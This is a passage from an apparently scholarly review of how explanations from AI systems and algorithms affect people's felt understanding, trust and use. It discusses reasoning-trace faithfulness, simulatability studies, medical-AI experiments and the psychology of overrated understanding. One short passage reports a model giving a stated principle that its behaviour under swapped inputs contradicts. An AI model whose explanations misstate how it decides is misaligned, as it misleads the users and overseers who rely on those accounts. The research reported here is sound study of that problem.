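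Faithfulness is hard to measure more generally because nobody has the true explanation for comparison. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) adds that many models are too large, or too closely guarded by their owners, to inspect with the usual methods. Researchers therefore check whether a model's behaviour is consistent with its explanation, for instance by deleting the words the explanation identifies as important and seeing whether the answer changes. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used checks of this kind and found that faithfulness varied greatly with the model and the task. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that such checks work for language models. A model may still give the same answer from general knowledge after the important words are deleted, or change its answer because of a missing comma.

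Even if a trace shapes the answer, readers may not be able to tell how. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) took traces that two models had written for simple arithmetic problems. They removed one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence changed in meaning, it had depended on the removed one. They then asked 80 people with university degrees which one of four candidate sentences had influenced the later one.

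Participants correctly identified which earlier sentence had influenced a later one 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. In one problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The sentence that influenced it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." When that sentence was removed, the model instead began to write about what to work out first. Removing a more obvious choice, the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint, made no difference, presumably because the problem also gives the length.

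This test is demanding, and people can fail it without misreading the arithmetic. Removing a sentence may change the order of a model's steps without changing its final answer. Still, participants read these traces as they would read a person's working, and they learned almost nothing from this about which sentences the model had depended on.

### Judging whether an answer is right

Chatbot users often just want to know whether an answer is right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether different kinds of text help users judge an answer's correctness. The questions came from JEE Advanced, a difficult entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry for India's institutes of technology. The participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but could rarely solve the problems themselves.

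Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Four questions were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random. They also randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. Everyone saw the question and R1's answer. One group saw nothing else, while the others also saw one of these texts:

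- **Reasoning trace:** everything R1 had written before its answer.
- **Summary:** a shorter version of the trace, written by GPT-4o-mini.
- **Supporting explanation:** an argument that the answer was correct, which another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterwards.
- **Arguments for and against:** reasons why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong, also written afterwards.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of wrong answers among those that participants judged correct. Someone who accepted every answer would score 50%.

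| What participants saw | Answers judged correct | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Supporting explanation | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

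Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and supporting explanations persuade people without informing them, but their figures only partly support this. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. They attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge, but random assignment should have made all five groups about equally knowledgeable. People who saw traces accepted many more right answers than the solution-only group and about the same share of wrong ones, so they apparently learned something useful from the traces. Supporting explanations fit the conclusion better, because people who saw them accepted more right answers and more wrong ones.

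Each acceptance rate is based on only about 100 judgements, so two groups could easily differ by ten points through chance. Participants accepted more right answers when they saw traces or supporting explanations, and these increases are just large enough to stand out from chance variation. Arguments for and against look promising, since accuracy was highest and false trust lowest when participants saw them. But they reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by only seven points, so a larger study would need to confirm the effect.

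After each judgement, participants also said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. This comes close to measuring felt understanding. The table shows how often they answered yes and how many of the wrong answers they accepted in each case. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

| Text | Rated helpful | Wrong answers accepted when helpful | Wrong answers accepted when not helpful |
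|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 56.5% | 84% | 22% |
| Summary | 64.0% | 71% | 18% |
| Supporting explanation | 83.0% | 60% | 50% |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 45% | 50% |

People rated the trace helpful least often and the supporting explanation most often. Yet the trace was the only text R1 had written on the way to its answer, and a different model had written the supporting explanation afterwards. A supporting explanation sets out a tidy solution, while a trace can go over the same step several times, so people may have been rating how well each text explained the mathematics. If so, they mistook understanding a solution for understanding how R1 had found it.

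When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted about 89% of the right answers and 84% of the wrong ones. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted about 53% of the right answers and 22% of the wrong ones, so they were better at telling the two apart. They also missed many more errors when they found a summary helpful than when they didn't, but the difference was small for the other two texts.

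These figures don't prove that convincing traces caused people to miss errors. Participants rated each text only after judging the answer, and someone who has just rejected an answer has little reason to call the text helpful. Wrong answers were also far more common than they would be with a model that does well on such problems. If a model is almost always right, accepting every answer is a good strategy.

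Judging an answer is also a different task from forward simulation, which means predicting what the model will answer. Someone can spot a mistake in one integral without knowing which integrals R1 will get wrong next, or predict that R1 will choose option A without knowing whether A is correct. Participants reported how well they understood the model but were tested on whether they could check its answers, so the experiment can't show whether the texts amplified the illusion.

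Findings from other studies differ on whether these texts affect how people feel. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divided traces for mathematical problems into steps that users could click to see what each one depended on. Users found this format more useful and easier to use than an ordinary trace. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), by contrast, explanations did not make people more confident in their decisions. Confidence averaged 5.70 out of 7 with an explanation of the AI's verdict, and 5.78 both with an explanation of its uncertainty and with no explanation. Confidence was already high without an explanation, which left limited room for an increase.

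### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested whether a model's explanations help people predict its answers to related questions. In one example, they asked GPT-4 whether it was hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. GPT-4 said yes and explained that most people in Morocco are Muslim and that pork is not common there. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. The explanation was sensible and factually sound, but it would mislead a reader about how GPT-4 would answer the related question.

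In Chen and colleagues' test of counterfactual simulatability, people read a model's answer and explanation, then decide what answer these imply for a related question. Questions with no implied answer are excluded. Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gives the implied answer. For explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, precision ranged from 77% to 84% on yes-or-no questions.

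Random guessing would be right half the time, but people may do better than that without an explanation, because they know the correct answer and expect the model to know it. Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people do without an explanation. They did show that the content of explanations matters, because precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when they made a model defend the answer it had not chosen.

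People also rated how factual and coherent each explanation was, and these ratings had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.02). Training a model to write explanations people like would therefore not necessarily make the model easier to predict. Reasoning traces were also not clearly better than explanations written after the answer. But in Hong and Roth's test with passages, traces helped far more, perhaps because they also showed what the model had found in the passage.

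Testing whether people can predict a model's output from its explanation is harder when the model writes longer texts. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model whose explanation is that a news summary should include the key event. From that explanation, a reader can predict that a summary of an article about the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony, but not how it will be worded. Researchers can therefore test whether people predict the general content of such a text, but not its exact wording.

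Mayne and colleagues added the missing comparison without explanations. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, short descriptions of people and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease. Five other language models then predicted the answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two features, first without the original model's explanation and then with it. Because predictors that are already accurate have less room to improve, Mayne and colleagues calculated

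$$\text{NSG}=\frac{a_1-a_0}{1-a_0}$$

where $a_0$ is the predictors' accuracy without explanations and $a_1$ their accuracy with them. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanations have provided 9 of the 30 points that were available, so this measure, the normalized simulatability gain, is 30%.

Explanations from all 18 models improved prediction accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations contain information about itself that another model's would lack. They replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% of the possible improvement for the GPT-5 models, and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma 3 models.

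Roughly nine-tenths of the benefit therefore came from reasons that another model could supply just as well. The remaining benefit was small but appeared in every family of models, which is evidence against Sarkar's view that a model's account of itself has no special standing. Access to a reasoning trace can't explain all of this remaining benefit, because the Gemma models don't write one.

Some explanations were seriously misleading. For 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue.

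These predictors were all language models, but *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also tested people. In the study, 28 volunteers predicted how GPT-4 would answer changed versions of yes-or-no questions. For example, one question asked whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the changed version replaced the car with a sports car. The volunteers first saw only the original question and GPT-4's answer, and later saw its explanation too.

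When participants saw explanations, their average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, an increase of almost 30% of the scale. But their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people anticipate the model, but an improvement this small could be due to chance.

Amplification would produce this pattern, and the study tested prediction rather than whether answers were right. But no group made its predictions twice without explanations, so some of the added confidence may have come from seeing the questions again. The volunteers also rated their confidence in individual predictions, not their understanding of GPT-4.

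The same study suggests that tests with AI predictors can exaggerate how much people learn. Explanations improved accuracy by about 15 points for a stronger language model, about 30 for a weaker one, and 2 for people. The comparison is rough because the AI predictors judged explanations from more models and could decline to guess, which left them more room to improve. But an AI predictor chose the same answer as people only about 60% of the time. The gains that Mayne and colleagues found may therefore be much smaller for human readers.

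Judging by their notes, the volunteers predicted well when the explanation stated a rule that also applied to the changed question, and poorly when the change affected something the explanation didn't cover. Sometimes a plausible detail led them to abandon a correct prediction. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, although the explanation, while relevant to the new question, did not settle it.

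## How felt understanding leads to trust and use

People who feel they understand a tool tend to be more willing to use it. If an explanation creates that feeling without teaching them what the tool will do, they may rely on a tool they shouldn't trust, or start using a good one they had avoided for no good reason. Cadario and colleagues studied this with medical AI, in five preregistered experiments with 2,699 people and a test with online advertisements.

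### Explaining a skin-cancer algorithm

In study 1 of Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020), participants read that a doctor or an algorithm would examine scans of their skin for cancer. They rated their understanding of this process from 1 to 7 before and after trying to explain it. The average fell from 5.08 to 4.52 for the doctor and from 3.99 to 3.83 for the algorithm. Only the drop for the doctor was significant, which fits the findings about judges and recruiters. In studies 2A and 2B, participants again felt they understood doctors better than algorithms.

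Studies 3A and 3B tested whether a short explanation makes people more willing to use the algorithm. Some participants saw a diagram of how a doctor or an algorithm assesses a photograph of a mole, and the others saw none. One diagram listed four features to check: asymmetry, border, colour and diameter. Another showed an algorithm comparing the mole with libraries of harmless and cancerous moles, and classifying it as high risk if it looked more like the cancerous ones. Participants then rated how likely they would be to use a service that relied on the doctor or the algorithm.

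The table gives the average ratings from the two experiments, in the same order throughout:

| What participants rated (1–7) | Without a diagram | With a diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the algorithm | 4.20 and 4.50 | 5.71 and 5.92 |
| Understanding of the doctor | 5.31 and 5.20 | 5.79 and 6.15 |
| Willingness to use the algorithm | 4.61 and 4.66 | 5.31 and 5.49 |
| Willingness to use the doctor | 5.18 and 5.73 | 5.32 and 6.07 |

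The diagrams raised felt understanding of the algorithm by about 1.5 points and willingness to use it by 0.7 to 0.8. They did not make people less willing to see a doctor. In one experiment, people who saw a diagram were as willing to use the algorithm as to see a doctor. In the other, they felt they understood the algorithm almost as well as the doctor, but were still 0.6 points less willing to use it. Feeling that they don't understand algorithms is therefore probably not the only reason people avoid them.

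People who saw a diagram rated their understanding before and after seeing it, while the others rated theirs only once. Some of the increase may therefore come from people trying to please the researchers.

It is also unclear how much of the increase was justified. Someone who has seen the diagram with the two libraries has learned that the algorithm looks for visual similarity, but not how it measures similarity or which moles it tends to get wrong. An average of 5.92 is high for people who have seen one diagram, since a 7 meant they completely understood the process. A better test would have been to show them new moles and ask how the algorithm would classify each one.

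### Advertising the app

Cadario and colleagues tested whether the effect occurs outside experiments by running two Google search advertisements for SkinVision, a phone app that assesses photographs of moles. The first said that the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous. The second explained that it checks how similar they are to cancerous moles in shape, size and colour. Over five days, the advertisements received 698 clicks from 14,013 displays. The click rate was 3.29% for the first advertisement and 6.36% for the second, which included the explanation.

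The people who clicked were looking for something online and had no researcher to please, so this result usefully supplements the ratings. But a click only took them to the app's page in Google's app store. They could click without installing the app, let alone trusting its assessment that a mole is harmless.

The study did not measure whether these people felt they understood the algorithm, so the advertisement may have worked for another reason. Someone who has just searched for the shape or colour of a mole might click on an advertisement that mentions those features because it looks more relevant. The two advertisements may also have reached different people. Judging by the click rates, Google displayed the explanatory one about 7,700 times and the other about 6,300 times. If Google's system chose which one to display based on the search, the comparison was not fully random.

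### Explanations that people don't read

An explanation may affect people who never read it. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024) found in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that people who believed they could access an explanation of an algorithm felt that they understood the algorithm better than people who did not, even if they never opened the explanation. For example, a bank customer who sees a link labelled "How we decided" next to her credit limit might never tap it and still feel that she knows roughly how the bank set the limit.

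A rise in felt understanding after an unread explanation is unusually clear evidence of amplification. The explanation can't have taught anyone how the algorithm works, so the whole increase is an error. In the experiments with skin-cancer diagrams, by contrast, people may have learned something, and at least part of the rise in their ratings could be accurate.

Ostinelli and colleagues attribute the effect to a feeling of empowerment. People who know they can look up an explanation feel more in control, and they mistake that feeling for understanding. The effect depended on how much people expected the explanation to help them use the algorithm more effectively, which fits this account.

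The false sense of understanding also led people to rely on the algorithm's recommendations without good reason. An offer to explain could give a customer some reason to trust the bank, because a company with something to hide would be less likely to make it. But she would learn nothing from the offer about how the bank calculates credit limits, so it can't justify a higher rating of her understanding.

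The finding matters for rules that require companies to make explanations available. A company could comply, and its customers could come to rely on its algorithm more even if hardly any of them read the explanation.

Felt understanding can also reduce worries about other aspects of a tool. In four online experiments, *Explaining how algorithms work reduces consumers' concerns* (Querci, 2022) found that detailed explanations of how AI algorithms work made people less concerned about their data being collected. Felt understanding accounted for part of this effect, and people with fewer concerns were more likely to adopt the technology. But if a fitness app explains only how it calculates a user's training plan, she still doesn't know who else receives her location, so the explanation gives her no reason to worry less about her data.

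### Adding written explanations to charts

Charts that explain AI models are often hard to read, and a language model can put them into words. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel tested how such text affects felt understanding and trust. They recruited 128 people online in August 2026 and showed them charts of local and global explanations from seven settings, including credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the texts, which explained how to read each chart, what it showed in this case and how the result could be useful.

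Every participant saw each of the seven charts twice, once with the text and once without, in random order. Each time, they rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that they understood how the model works and that they trusted its prediction.

| Rating (1–5) | Chart only | Chart with text | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 | 0.35 |
| Trust | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.26 |

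Both increases were highly significant. They were slightly larger (0.43 and 0.30) in an earlier version of the experiment, which had 63 participants and used texts by the older model GPT-4o. In the main experiment, only 75 of the 128 participants passed all the attention and honesty checks, but the increases among those 75 were about the same as in the full group.

The text raised felt understanding most for the charts that people found hardest. The largest increase, 0.53 points, was for a heatmap of a circuit board. People who rarely used tools for explaining AI also gained more than frequent users. They may have learned more because the charts were new to them, but Truss and colleagues mention overconfidence as another possibility.

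The experiment did not test participants' actual understanding, so it can't distinguish between these two possibilities. Although the text had six parts, participants spent only about 5% longer on pages that included it, a difference that could be due to chance. Some may have read the text instead of studying the chart, but others may have skimmed it. If some did skim it, part of the increase could resemble what Ostinelli and colleagues found with explanations that people never opened.

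The researchers had also instructed the language model to end each text with how the chart helps real users, and to include improvements in accuracy where these were available. The text for the circuit board reported that heatmaps had raised the share of defects that inspectors detected from 82% to 93%. This is a good reason to trust the system more, but it doesn't explain how the system works. Participants who saw only the chart did not get this information, so the experiment compares a chart alone with a chart plus both explanation and recommendation.

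### What mediation analysis can show

Truss and colleagues also asked whether the text raised trust by raising felt understanding. They used mediation analysis, which splits the text's effect on trust into a part that goes through felt understanding, the mediator, and a part that doesn't.

For each participant, they calculated how much higher her average ratings were with the text than without it. They then fitted a line relating the two differences:

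$$\Delta T_i = c' + b\,\Delta U_i + e_i$$

Here $\Delta T_i$ is the difference in participant *i*'s trust, $\Delta U_i$ is the difference in her felt understanding, and $e_i$ is the gap between $\Delta T_i$ and the line's value. The slope *b* was 0.682, so if one participant's felt understanding rose by a point more than another's, her trust tended to rise by 0.682 points more. The full analysis also includes each participant's average rating of understanding, but this doesn't change the calculations below.

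The text raised felt understanding by an average of *a* = 0.351 points. Multiplying this by the slope gives the indirect effect, which is the rise in trust that one would expect from the rise in felt understanding:

$$a \times b = 0.351 \times 0.682 = 0.239$$

The indirect effect makes up 94% of the total 0.255-point rise in trust. The remaining 0.016 points are the direct effect, $c'$, which was too small to distinguish from zero. To estimate the margin of error, Truss and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples from their participants and repeated the calculation for each. In 95% of these samples, the indirect effect was between 0.115 and 0.380.

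People's ratings of their understanding and their trust in the model rose together, but this doesn't establish that feeling they understood it better made them trust it more. The researchers randomly decided whether people saw the text first or second, so they can be fairly confident that the text caused both increases. They did not randomly assign people to feel more or less understanding, so the slope *b* is a correlation, and something else could have produced it.

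Suppose ten people rate their understanding of a model and their trust in it, with and without a well-written text. Four of them like the text and give both ratings one point higher with it. The other six give the same ratings both times. Both averages rise by 0.4, so *a* is 0.4. Everyone who rated their understanding a point higher also rated their trust a point higher, so *b* is 1. The indirect effect is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so the analysis attributes the entire rise in trust to felt understanding, even though the four people raised both ratings only because they liked the text.

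Something similar could easily happen with real ratings. Participants in the chart experiment answered one question for each rating, on the same page and the same five-point scale. A person in a good mood or impressed by the writing might choose a higher number for both.

The effect could also run the other way, with trust in a model making people feel that they understand it. In the ten-person example, swapping the two ratings gives the same result, with trust accounting for the entire rise in felt understanding. In the chart experiment, trust accounts for about 0.22 of the 0.35-point rise in felt understanding, based on a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads. The figures alone can't show which direction is right. Truss and colleagues note that the indirect effect doesn't establish a causal mechanism, because they measured felt understanding without manipulating it.

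A mediation analysis that includes actual understanding has similar limits. In the experiment by Gong and colleagues in which 130 people imagined needing an infusion, participants trusted pharmacists more than robots, by 5.75 to 4.78 on a seven-point scale. Felt understanding accounted for 0.61 points of this difference and actual understanding for −0.01. Trust therefore seems to depend on felt understanding. The analysis is weaker evidence that actual understanding doesn't matter, because participants did no better than guessing on the test and their scores could hardly predict whom they trusted. A good test that some people could pass might have given a different result.

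The trust questions could also have favoured the pharmacists for reasons unrelated to understanding. For one question, participants said whether they trusted the pharmacists or robots to tell them about a mistake. People may doubt that a robot would report a mistake even if they know exactly how it fills a syringe.

To test whether felt understanding causes trust, researchers need to change it while leaving everything else the same. Ostinelli and colleagues came closer to this because their participants hadn't read the explanation, so its style couldn't have influenced them. But an available explanation may also make a company seem open, so their method doesn't completely isolate felt understanding.

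### Whether the extra trust is justified

Cadario and colleagues regard any increase in trust from felt understanding mainly as an opportunity. They note that medical AI is cheap to provide at scale and often more accurate than doctors, yet patients are reluctant to use it. Patients wrongly think they understand their doctors, so only the algorithm's opacity puts them off. On this view, felt understanding removes an unjustified barrier. Cadario told the news site Science|Business that explanations are ethically right and also good for developers, "because it will drive adoption."

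A field study by Gong and colleagues shows how strong the reluctance can be. They asked 200 patients at a large public hospital in western China whether pharmacists or robots should prepare their infusions. They told the patients that both options were free and performed about equally well, yet 187 (93.5%) chose the pharmacists. This choice did the patients no harm if the two really were equally good, but the same preference could be harmful if the robots made fewer mistakes or if patients had to wait longer for a pharmacist.

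The opposing view is that felt understanding creates trust whether or not the tool deserves it. Suppose one skin-cancer app detects 95 out of 100 melanomas and another detects only 60. Both compare photographs with libraries of known moles, so the same diagram accurately describes both. Seeing the diagram would probably increase people's willingness to use either app by about the same amount. That would help many users of the better app get treatment early. But the other app would wrongly reassure 40 out of every 100 users with a melanoma, and some might put off seeing a doctor.

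According to both views, an explanation makes people more willing to use a tool. They differ mainly in their assumptions about how good the tool is. Greater willingness to use skin-cancer apps would mostly be good if regulators kept poor ones off the market, but it would do more harm if many poor ones were available.

Patients may also be able to trust an algorithm for good reasons without understanding it. A person choosing between the two apps would learn more from how many melanomas each one misses than from the diagram. *Testing the effectiveness of using psychology-intuitive information to promote responsible AI* (Antonicelli, Balagué and Safra, 2026) reports five studies with over 1,000 participants, which found that information about the amount and quality of an algorithm's training data can bring people's perceptions closer to its actual reliability. Science|Business reports that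 Jelena Malinina of the European Consumer Organisation, a lobby group, doubts that patients can be expected to learn how medical AI works. She suggests that intermediaries who understand the technology could help both patients and doctors.

Explanations don't always increase use, either. Haubitz's *How Algorithm Complexity Drives the Effects on Use of Advice* describes an experiment in which two groups received the same advice about spare parts from a simple algorithm. Participants said they would appreciate transparency, but those who received an explanation of the algorithm's principles followed its advice less often. Perhaps they saw how simple it was and thought they could do better. Whether they were right to ignore the advice depends, again, on how good it was.

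### An experiment to separate the two views

To find out whether explanations help people trust the right tools, researchers need to test explanations with both a good tool and a poor one. Participants should do a task whose answers they can't easily check, such as judging moles. Researchers would randomly assign each participant to one tool and one of three conditions: no explanation, an informative explanation, or an equally long and fluent text that only restates what the tool does. Participants would rate their understanding, predict the tool's output for new cases and decide when to follow its advice. They should earn money for correct decisions, since people's actions can differ from the trust they report.

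The main result would be the difference between the explanation's effects on the two tools:

$$D=(P_{\text{good},E}-P_{\text{good},0})-(P_{\text{poor},E}-P_{\text{poor},0})$$

Here *P* is the share of cases in which people follow the tool's advice, with an explanation (*E*) or without one (0). Suppose people follow each tool's advice half the time without an explanation. If the explanation raises this to 70% for the good tool and lowers it to 40% for the poor one, *D* is 30 percentage points, and the explanation has helped people see which tool deserves their trust. If it raises the share to 70% for both, *D* is zero, and people trust both tools more but are no better at telling which one deserves it.

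If the text that only restates the task raised felt understanding and use as much as the informative explanation did, that would suggest people were responding to the feeling of having received an explanation rather than to what they learned from it.

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) came close to this design. It compared classifiers that were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time, each with a faithful explanation, an unfaithful one or none. Explanations did not raise stated trust in any classifier, even the worst, and lowered it for the best. This is only partly reassuring, because a classifier that is wrong 97% of the time is easy to recognise as poor. Patients would find it much harder to recognise a poor skin-cancer app, such as one that misses 40% of melanomas.

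The same study shows why researchers should observe behaviour as well as collect ratings. People reported the same level of trust in the best classifier whether its explanation was faithful or unfaithful, but they followed its recommendations more often when the explanation was faithful.

*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) found that participants were more accepting of an AI system with low accuracy if they could interpret its reasoning or challenge it. They also often considered a decision fair if they could understand it. A lender's customers might similarly accept an inaccurate model because they can follow its reasons.

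Explanations from the same AI tool can both help and mislead people, because even a good tool is sometimes wrong. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which explanations from language models improved laypeople's diagnoses by about 13% when the AI was right and worsened them by about 21% when it was wrong. If these are percentage points, the explanations would improve laypeople's average accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about 62% of the time. That average would not show the cases in which a fluent explanation led someone to abandon a correct diagnosis. Physicians in the study were no less accurate when the AI gave them bad advice with a convincing explanation, presumably because they could judge the advice for themselves.

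## Which causes of the illusion AI explanations set off

When a bank's lenders overrate their understanding of a loan model, the remedy that would help depends on the cause. The bank could take away the chart explaining the model before the lenders judge new applicants, ask them a more precise question about what they know, or have them work out more for themselves. Psychologists have proposed several causes, mostly to explain what people think they know about devices such as zippers and about facts they have looked up. Researchers often assume that the same causes operate when people read an AI explanation, but few have tested this.

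### Four causes from the original research

Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people mistake what they can see for what they remember, which would explain why ratings were higher for devices with visible parts. A table of Shapley values could mislead a lender in the same way. While it is on the screen, she can easily say what counted against an applicant, and she may think she could do so without it.

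*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, by the psychologists Jeffrey Zemla and Daniel Corral, offers another possible explanation for the link between visible parts and high ratings. Devices with mostly visible parts also tend to have fewer parts, so people may really understand them better. To rule this out, Zemla and Corral asked 329 students to rate how well they understood the same 41 devices, from staplers to air fryers. Half saw photographs of each device whole, and the others saw photographs with its parts exposed, such as a stapler in six pieces. Students who saw whole devices rated their understanding at 5.37 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.22 for those who saw the parts. Seeing the parts lowered ratings for 40 of the 41 devices.

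This result may be compatible with Rozenblit and Keil's, although it looks like the opposite. A person who sees a stapler taken apart may discover parts she didn't know it had, whereas the parts she can see on a bicycle in the street are ones she has seen many times. Visible parts might therefore increase people's sense of understanding only when they look familiar. The table in the lending experiment listed familiar features such as credit history and number of dependents. A picture of the hundred decision trees behind it would have been less familiar, like the parts inside the stapler.

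People may also mistake knowing what something does, or what it consists of, for knowing how it works. Rozenblit and Keil tested this with natural phenomena such as the tides, which have no purpose that people could confuse with their mechanism. The illusion still appeared, but it was somewhat smaller than for devices. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and they concluded that the confusion was a small factor.

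Later experiments suggest that confusion about which kind of knowledge to rate matters more. Zemla and Corral report that Alter, Oppenheimer and Zemla (2010) found a smaller illusion when they asked people how the parts of a ballpoint pen enable it to work instead of how a ballpoint pen works. The illusion also shrank when Silk-Eglit and Kurtz asked about physical workings. Their participants had all first received the original training in how to use the scale, but some evidently still rated a different kind of knowledge.

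In their second experiment, Zemla and Corral dropped the photographs and had 381 students rate the devices again. For each device, some students also judged a statement about an unrelated mechanism, such as that scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound. Others judged a statement about a function, such as that people use alarm clocks to wake up on time, and a control group judged none. Ratings averaged 4.84 in the mechanism group, 5.10 in the function group and 5.11 in the control group. The similar ratings in the function and control groups suggest that people think about function unless something directs their attention elsewhere.

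The statements about mechanisms were also harder, so they may just have made students doubt themselves, as failed explanations did in the experiments by Meyers and colleagues. Zemla and Corral have some evidence against this. A general loss of confidence should have lowered all ratings equally, but the devices whose ratings fell most after the statements tended to be the same ones whose ratings fell most when students saw their parts (*r* = 0.32).

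The parts of a loan model are its features, and the mechanism is how it combines them. A lender who knows all seven features and their average importance can still be wrong about an applicant because the features interact. A counterfactual is closer to knowledge of function. An applicant can learn from it how to get the loan, much as someone can learn from a manual how to pair a phone with a speaker.

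Another proposed cause is that explanations have no clear end, unlike a recipe, which is finished when the cake is baked. Shiffrin and colleagues note that even "What is water?" leads from molecules to atoms and on to why water freezes. People who don't know what a full explanation would contain can stop early and think they have finished.

Some AI explanations may make the illusion worse by appearing complete. An applicant's Shapley values add up exactly to the difference between his predicted risk and the average prediction, yet they don't show what the model would predict if he had one more dependent. Researchers could easily test whether people take such a sum as a sign that nothing is missing, for example by leaving out the smaller contributions for half of the participants.

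Finally, people get little practice in explaining. Someone who has burnt several cakes has a fair idea of how well she bakes, but she has probably never tried to explain how a lock works, so she has no failures to remember. Few lenders ever have to explain their bank's model in enough detail to get stuck.

Rozenblit and Keil's comparison of devices with procedures can't show which of these causes matters most. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) points out that procedures have clearer ends, that people practise them more, and that people are less likely to confuse function with mechanism. Each difference could explain why people judge their knowledge of procedures more accurately.

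### Abstract thinking, effort and ease

Alter and colleagues proposed that people overrate their understanding of devices because they think about them abstractly, in terms of purposes and general features. In one of their five experiments, participants first explained either why or how they do things such as getting dressed or backing up a computer. Explaining why was meant to make them think more abstractly than explaining how. Participants who had explained why then overrated their understanding more than those who had explained how.

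Zemla, who also worked on that study, and Corral note that the task did not affect people's first ratings. This is a problem for the theory, because abstract thinking should inflate people's sense of understanding before they try to explain. The groups must have differed mainly in their ratings afterwards. Perhaps people in a concrete frame of mind wrote better explanations and so had less reason to lower their ratings.

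Körner and colleagues investigated the question by studying power, which earlier research had linked to abstract thinking, in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total. In the first, 163 people, mostly students, imagined either choosing a flatmate for their large apartment or urgently needing a room in an unattractive one. Imagining power made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on the illusion of explanatory depth. Because power is an indirect way to change how abstractly people think, this result alone is only weak evidence for or against Alter and colleagues' theory. But Körner and colleagues also statistically analysed the earlier experiments on abstract thinking and judged the evidence for a link with the illusion to be weak.

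If the theory is right, the explanation "The model mostly looks at credit history" should create a larger illusion than a list of each factor's exact contribution, because the sentence is more abstract. None of the experiments with AI explanations has compared the two while keeping the information the same.

People might also overrate their understanding because checking what they know takes mental effort. Gaviria and Corredor asked students to rate how well they understood events in their country's history. Some had to rate quickly while remembering patterns of dots and syllables, which left them less capacity to think about their answers. Among the 255 students whose data they analysed, this extra load had no direct effect on the illusion.

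In an unplanned analysis, Gaviria and Corredor found that the load was associated with worse performance on the memory tasks, which was in turn associated with a larger illusion. They suggest that people need spare mental capacity to judge their understanding well. However, they did not randomly assign how well students remembered the dots, so this is only weak evidence. Students who were careless with the dots may also have been careless with the ratings.

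Effort and ease should also be considered separately. An easy explanation may leave a reader more capacity to notice gaps, but it may also make her feel that there are none. Zemla and Corral describe research in which people thought they understood findings about the brain better when they saw brain images than a bar graph with the same information. In another study, people became more confident that they could land a plane safely after watching a video of a pilot landing one, although a professional pilot called the video "100% useless".

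The brain images resemble the heatmaps in Schuff and colleagues' experiment with restaurant reviews, where heatmaps made a program seem somewhat more predictable than bar charts of the same numbers. This is one of the few experiments in which researchers changed how an AI explanation looked without changing what it contained, but it doesn't show why the heatmaps had this effect. They might have been easier to read, or the coloured words might have reminded people of their own reasons for calling a review positive.

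### Access mistaken for knowledge

People who can look something up may feel that they already know it. In *Searching for Explanations*, Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) had some participants search the internet for explanations, such as how a zipper works, while others did not use the internet. Those who had searched then rated themselves better able to answer questions on unrelated subjects, even when their searches had turned up no useful answer.

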